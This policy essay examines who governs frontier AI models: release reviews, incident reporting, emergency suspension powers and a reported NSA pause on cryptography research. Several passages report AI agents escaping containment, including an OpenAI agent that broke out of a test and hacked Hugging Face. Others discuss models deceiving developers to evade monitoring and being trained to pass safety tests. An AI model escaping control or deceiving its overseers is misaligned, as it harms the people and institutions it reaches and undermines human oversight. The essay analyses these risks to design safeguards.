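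Judges can do much more when the government has to show its evidence. In February and March, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal business. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in late August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record behind it "slim" and ruled that an "empty invocation of national security" did not justify retaliation, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. But Anthropic waited about six months for that ruling, longer than most frontier models keep their lead.

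### How the United States reviews foreign investments

The United States already follows published rules when making some decisions based on secret intelligence. For example, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security.

Most filings are voluntary, but if a buyer doesn't file, the president can force it to sell the business years later. Once the committee clears a deal, the buyer is generally safe from a forced sale unless it gave false information or breaks its promises.

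The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. If the case then goes to the president, the president has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. Courts can't review the president's finding that a deal threatens national security.

Courts can review how the government treated the buyer. In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and the government never showed the company its evidence. In 2014, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Constitution entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. The court did not review the president's judgment and gave Ralls no right to classified material.

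A similar rule would have helped Anthropic in June. Amazon's researchers had found the Fable 5 bypass, so Commerce could probably have put the evidence in writing without exposing an intelligence source. Courts sometimes let officials act first in a real emergency and hear from the company soon afterwards, so the rule might not have delayed the order.

Fixed procedures don't keep politics out of decisions. President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump approved the purchase five months later on new terms. The deadlines are also less strict than they look, because companies can restart the review period by withdrawing a filing and submitting it again.

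### How the government decides which software flaws to disclose

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process deals with a problem closer to AI testing. When an American agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, the government must decide whether to tell the maker, so that the flaw can be fixed for everyone, or keep it secret for spying. A board with members from ten agencies makes the decision, and the NSA runs its secretariat.

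At first the government kept the process secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act in 2014 and eventually obtained a redacted copy of the rules. In 2017 the White House published a full charter. It lists what the board weighs, including how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. It also sets deadlines of a few working days for each step and provides for a majority vote if the agencies can't agree.

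The individual cases remain classified. Foreign spies know that the board considers how widely people use a product, but not which flaws the NSA has kept secret. No public evidence shows that the charter has harmed American intelligence, though any such evidence would probably be classified too.

Outsiders still can't tell whether the board follows its own criteria. A public summary for 2023 gave the number of flaws the government had disclosed, 39, but not the number it had kept secret. Agencies can also leave a flaw out of the process if they promised whoever supplied it to keep it confidential.

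### Which features could carry over to AI

| Feature | Where it exists now | How it could work for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadlines | Both processes | Up to 30 days for the agencies, then a few days for the president to settle a disagreement |
| Protection after clearance | Foreign investments | The model stays available unless the developer misled the testers or someone finds a serious new fault |
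| Access to unclassified evidence | Foreign investments, since the Ralls ruling | The developer sees the test results and any jailbreak, and can reply |
| Public criteria, secret cases | Software flaws | Officials publish a general description of the threshold and keep the test tasks classified |
| Yearly public figures | Both processes | Officials report how many models they reviewed, how many they asked companies to hold back, and for how long |

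The 105-day investment timetable would be too slow, since it could use up most of a model's lead over its rivals. Developers would benefit most from the protection after clearance, and Anthropic had no similar protection when it released Fable 5.

The White House could adopt most of the list immediately. It needs no new law to publish the procedure, a general threshold and yearly figures, or to show a company unclassified evidence. A binding clearance probably needs an act of Congress, because an executive order can't stop a later president from changing the policy and using export controls on a model that officials had cleared.

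### Evidence that could decide it

The judge in Protect Democracy's case could settle part of the dispute by reading the seven pages in private, which the Freedom of Information Act allows. If only a few lines dealt with intelligence, the government could black them out and publish the rest. If secret methods appeared on every page, the White House would look more reasonable. This review would decide only whether to publish the framework, because the benchmark is a separate document.

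The government could test whether publishing a description of the threshold would help anyone cheat the classified tests. It could ask two teams of skilled engineers to train a dangerous model to pass those tests as harmless, and give the proposed public description to only one team. If that team succeeded no more often than the other, over enough attempts to rule out luck, publishing the description would give cheats little help. The NSA would still have to judge separately whether the wording exposed a source.

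An inspector general with a security clearance could check for favouritism by comparing pairs of models with similar scores and safeguards. The case for publishing individual reasons would be much stronger if officials had kept similar models waiting for very different periods without recording why, and weaker if they had treated the pairs alike even without outside scrutiny.

It will be easier to judge whether the framework works as a licence once a large developer releases a covered model without joining. If officials do nothing, the administration is probably right to describe the framework as voluntary, but few developers will still call it that if BIS sends the company an export-control letter the same week.

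## Who orders mitigation after a model is released or an incident occurs

A model can pass every test and still prove dangerous in use. The warning about Fable 5's jailbreak reached the Treasury two days after the model went on sale. After such a warning, somebody has to decide whether to require a patch, restrict access or withdraw the model, usually with much less information than they would like.

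Waiting a week for a second test before a release affects only the people who want the model, but waiting a week during an attack may give the attacker another week. Early information about an incident is also unreliable. Suppose several hospitals lose their patient records on the same night, and engineers find traces of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own). On the first morning, nobody may know whether a criminal launched the agent, whether it escaped from a laboratory, or which company's model it runs on. Withdrawing the wrong model would leave the attack running and take a tool away from the people trying to stop it.

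The officials who understand the model may also know little about the field where the harm occurs. AI specialists know whether a new safeguard would stop the agent, but they need the health ministry, which can't judge the safeguard itself, to tell them which hospitals can work on paper for a day.

### One emergency authority or several sector regulators

Some reformers want a single official to be able to suspend any model in an emergency, as the Secretary of Homeland Security could under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The developer would deal with one official, who would weigh competing needs, such as those of hospitals and banks. If several regulators share the job, each may wait for another to act first.

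Others would leave emergencies to the regulators of fields such as health, finance and energy. These regulators already have legal powers over the organisations in their field, and a mistake by one of them does less damage elsewhere. If one authority hesitates, others can still act. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU's aviation agency followed on 12 March. The American regulator, which had certified the aircraft, did not ground it until 13 March.

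Who should order mitigation depends largely on where the fault lies. If a bank carelessly connects a sound model to its payment system, the bank's regulator can order it to disconnect the model without affecting hospitals that use the same model. But if a jailbreak works for every customer, only the developer can fix it, and several regulators might send the developer conflicting orders. A government could therefore let sector regulators control how their own industries use a model, and authorize one body to give orders to the developer.

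The United States adopted a similar compromise for major cyberattacks in 2016. A directive from President Obama assigned the FBI to pursue the attackers, Homeland Security to help the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to supply intelligence, with a temporary group to coordinate them. The directive did not give any of them the power to suspend an AI model.

### Who must report an incident and who can act on it

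| | Who must report, and how fast | Who assesses the incident | Who can order a model's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of the most capable models, "without undue delay" | AI Office | The Commission, for the EU market |
| United Kingdom | No general duty on AI developers; essential services have 72 hours to report cyber incidents | Probably AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre | Nobody has an express power |
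| China | Network operators, within one to four hours for serious cyber incidents | The internet regulator, the police and the ministry concerned | Officials can suspend a public service, but can't recall published weights |
| United States | Large developers report to California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; no general federal duty | No fixed office | Nobody has a general power |

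In the EU, the voluntary code of practice adds deadlines to the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents. A developer that has signed the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be long after an attack. If the target is a hospital, it must separately warn national authorities within 24 hours under EU cybersecurity law. A national cyber team could therefore know about the attack days before the AI Office does, and someone would have to notice that the two reports concern the same event. The Commission could then restrict or recall the model.

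Rules that encourage companies to share information can also keep it from officials who need it. Germany's new AI Security Institute is starting with staff and resources from two existing agencies, one of which helps enforce the AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, suggests that the new institute should perhaps give those agencies only general findings, because developers may reveal less if what they share can lead to enforcement (LawAI (2026)). That makes sense for routine tests, but the institute should be able to pass on specific findings when danger is imminent.

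Britain assigns each kind of emergency to a lead department. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would be the natural lead if a model were failing everywhere, and the health department if the damage were mainly in hospitals. In the worst crises, ministers and officials meet in a central committee, COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR can settle a dispute between departments within hours, but it has no legal powers of its own, so a minister still needs statutory authority to carry out its decisions.

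No British statute expressly lets a minister withdraw a frontier model because it is dangerous. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make regulations in a grave emergency. These lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. No government used that power in the Act's first 20 years. Ministers would probably start by asking the developer to act, and the developer could refuse.

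China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and added AI security to the risks it covers. The plan classifies emergencies by severity, and higher levels of government step in when lower ones can't cope. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical systems one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours. The 2023 measures on generative AI also let officials suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Chinese officials can therefore act on a domestic chatbot faster than European officials can, although these rules deal mainly with network security and content. It is less clear who would have to report a model that escaped its developer's control without disrupting a network.

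### What the American clearinghouse and reporting rules cover

The clearinghouse that the White House ordered in June coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real, and decides which patches are most urgent. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly under the name Gold Eagle, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). Banks, utilities, and AI and security companies use it to avoid duplicating work on the same flaws, though the White House would not name the participants.

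If a model found a flaw in widely used banking software, Gold Eagle could help get it fixed before criminals exploited it. But the programme can't make the developer change the model, and companies join voluntarily. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

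Emil Michael's committee of the Super Intelligence Force is planning a breach-notification protocol that would come closer to incident reporting for models. Reports on the plan do not specify who would receive a warning of a breach or jailbreak, how quickly a company would have to send it, or whether the recipient could order any action. Without a deadline, a company could wait until it finished its own investigation, which would make the warning less useful.

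California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer. The Office of Emergency Services has experience with earthquakes and wildfires and can alert other agencies quickly, but the Act doesn't let it order a model's withdrawal.

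The Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So a company might not have to report a serious loss of control that happened to injure nobody.

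### AI agents that broke out of their makers' control

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on some of its most advanced models had broken out of a security test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site (Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). By late August, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AISI had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI.

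In its first public response, the White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 23 July 2026). OpenAI itself decided whether to stop its tests or change how it isolated them, and no federal agency is publicly known to have ordered either step.

In September, after more incidents had come to light, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" but cited no law that required it. Six companies then signed the White House Accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. ABC News reported that more than a month later, the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. The decision therefore stayed with the companies. In Europe, the AI Office had legal authority to demand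 answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but by early December it had not publicly ordered either company to change anything.

The agent escaped from a test inside the company, so withdrawing a product would have been the wrong remedy. It would have been more useful to order a halt to similar tests until an outsider had checked that the agents couldn't reach the internet. No American official clearly has the power to order this. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the escape to California, because nobody is known to have been injured and lawyers could argue about whether the agent had deceived its developer or the test was designed to provoke what it did.

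AISI would normally be one of the best-qualified bodies to investigate an escaped agent, but this incident happened at AISI, and it shouldn't be the only judge of its own mistakes. One model is American aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to order them. Investigators who can't punish anyone may also get franker answers.

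Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said in August that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a government response defined before the next major incident. Congress could start with reporting and investigation, which don't require agreement on who may shut a model down. Officials would also have learned from them in July whether other laboratories had similar gaps in their test environments.

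### The reported request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The newspaper's sources said the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). By 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

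*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a slightly different account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

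On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had promptly told the government. They were consulting officials on "what to disclose and when", had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods (Anthropic (2026)). They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not mention a request or announce a pause.

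Three days later, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the reports of a request. If the agency means only that it isn't slowing AI in general, it could still have asked for a pause in one small area.

Nobody has publicly identified a legal basis for the request. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The Accord is voluntary, so on the public evidence the government asked and each company decided for itself. The companies may not have felt entirely free to refuse, given what had happened to Anthropic in June.

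The US government has tried orders and requests on cryptographers before. In 1978, at the NSA's urging, it used a law on secret patents to bar George Davida, a researcher in Wisconsin, from discussing an encryption device. After protests, it lifted the order within months. A panel of academics and officials then proposed a voluntary system in which researchers would show the NSA their papers before publication. Voluntary review caused less conflict, but it applied to papers ready to publish. The NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly concerned whether the research should take place at all.

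There are good arguments for and against such a pause. If the files are easy to steal, every new result could help a foreign intelligence service, and a small, well-guarded team lowers that risk. But the companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The choice depends mostly on how close adversaries are to those discoveries, which the NSA is better placed to know than the companies.

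The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it could benefit from a new weakness for as long as the affected systems go unrepaired. In December, however, it publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards that the companies say do not share these weaknesses. That is some evidence that it is not acting on this interest. A named official outside the agency should still approve any pause, set an end date and hear the companies' objections. Officials could do all this in secret if publicity would help an attacker.

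VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he doesn't name. He compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, though he considers its approach to the encryption problem smart and proactive. If his report is right, officials have made more release decisions than the public record shows, and outsiders can't check whether those decisions were good.

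### Who should warn the public

The first warnings about encryption came from several sources. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers thought the attack was impractical, and it was unrelated to the weaknesses that the companies had reported privately. On 2 December, three government offices stated that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use (NSA). The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

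The two government messages are compatible because spies can store encrypted military files and read them years later, so those networks have reason to hurry even if nobody can break the encryption today. But Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, plunged. By Saturday an unnamed official was assuring the public there was no need to hoard food.

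The companies and the White House coordinated their statements that day. They could have done so from the start if one office had been responsible for telling the public what was wrong, who needed to act and how soon. That office wouldn't need power over the companies or over other agencies' technical judgments.

### Whether to create a legal power to suspend a model

The European Commission and China can both legally halt a frontier system already in use. The Commission gained its powers in August, and China could already suspend services before then. Britain broadly lacks such a power, as does the United States unless officials can use a law written for something else. In May, TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* quoted the lawyer Andrellos Mitchell, along with other lawyers and business people. Mitchell said that no government could legally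 halt such a system.

A government's authority to order a shutdown is different from a developer's ability to switch off its model. Without that ability, an order may be useless, because the company might not know which copies are running or who depends on them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models.

The political objection is that a government could use shutdown power against a company it disliked. Ryoji Morii, who runs the consultancy Insynergy, told TechRound that shutdown authority can be abused if it is too concentrated and becomes useless in a crisis if it is too diffuse. Another contributor would give the authority to an independent international body. That would reduce the risk of favouritism by one government, but no such body exists, and the United States and China would both have to accept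 its orders.

Time limits are the most common response to the fear of abuse, and they also make sense because a longer suspension needs stronger evidence to justify its cost. Suppose suspending a popular model costs $50 million a day, and officials fear an attack that would cost $2 billion. A three-day suspension costs $150 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 7.5% chance of preventing the attack (150 ÷ 2,000). A 30-day suspension costs $1.5 billion and would need more than a 75% chance. An official could therefore reasonably act on thin evidence for three days, but should need much stronger evidence to continue. The law would also have to limit renewals, or officials could keep extending a three-day order for months.

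Fast review is the other main safeguard. Mike Litvinenko, a technology executive, proposed in TechRound that the power belong to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. In aviation, when the FAA suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether the emergency is real. The NTSB must rule on that request within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. An AI developer could have a similar right, although a judge would need independent technical advice to decide so quickly whether a jailbreak was dangerous.

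The technical objection is harder to answer. Mitchell told TechRound that a switch requires a central point of control, which AI lacks because people can copy and modify a model's weights. This is true of published or stolen weights, but much less true of a closed model that runs only on computers the developer controls or rents. Anthropic took two such models offline in under five hours in June.

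Officials could slow the spread of a published model by ordering hosting sites to remove its files and cloud companies to stop running it. This might keep the model from careless users and some criminals, but a foreign intelligence service would probably already have a copy. Repairing the software that the model can attack would then protect people better than pursuing copies, and a clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle is most useful in this situation.

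Withdrawing a model can also do harm when hospitals and banks use it to defend themselves. An emergency law should therefore let officials choose a milder order, such as blocking one kind of request or limiting the model to vetted users. Such an order could stop most misuse on the first night of an incident while letting these institutions keep using the model for defense.

### Rehearsing an order before an emergency

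A rehearsal can show whether these powers would work before anyone has to use them. In June 2024, CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours talking through their response to an invented attack involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September and used the lessons in a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents.

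Those exercises tested whether people would share what they knew, but not whether an official could order a developer to withdraw a model. No government is publicly known to have rehearsed such an order. CISA's experience may also go unused. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the Super Intelligence Force when Trump announced it.

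A fuller exercise could begin at 3 a.m. on a Sunday with a report that criminals are using a jailbroken model against hospitals. Officials would have to identify the model, reach someone at the developer with authority to act, and find a legal basis for an order. The developer would try to block the dangerous requests on a test copy while keeping other functions running. A health official would work out which hospitals would lose their own defences, and a judge would hear the developer's objection. Observers would record how long each step took and any disagreements about who was in charge.

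Exercises help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. In 2016, Britain's Exercise Cygnus tested the response to a flu pandemic and found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Most of its recommendations were still unfinished when the Covid-19 pandemic began. An AI exercise should therefore end by naming an official responsible for each fix and setting a date to repeat the exercise.
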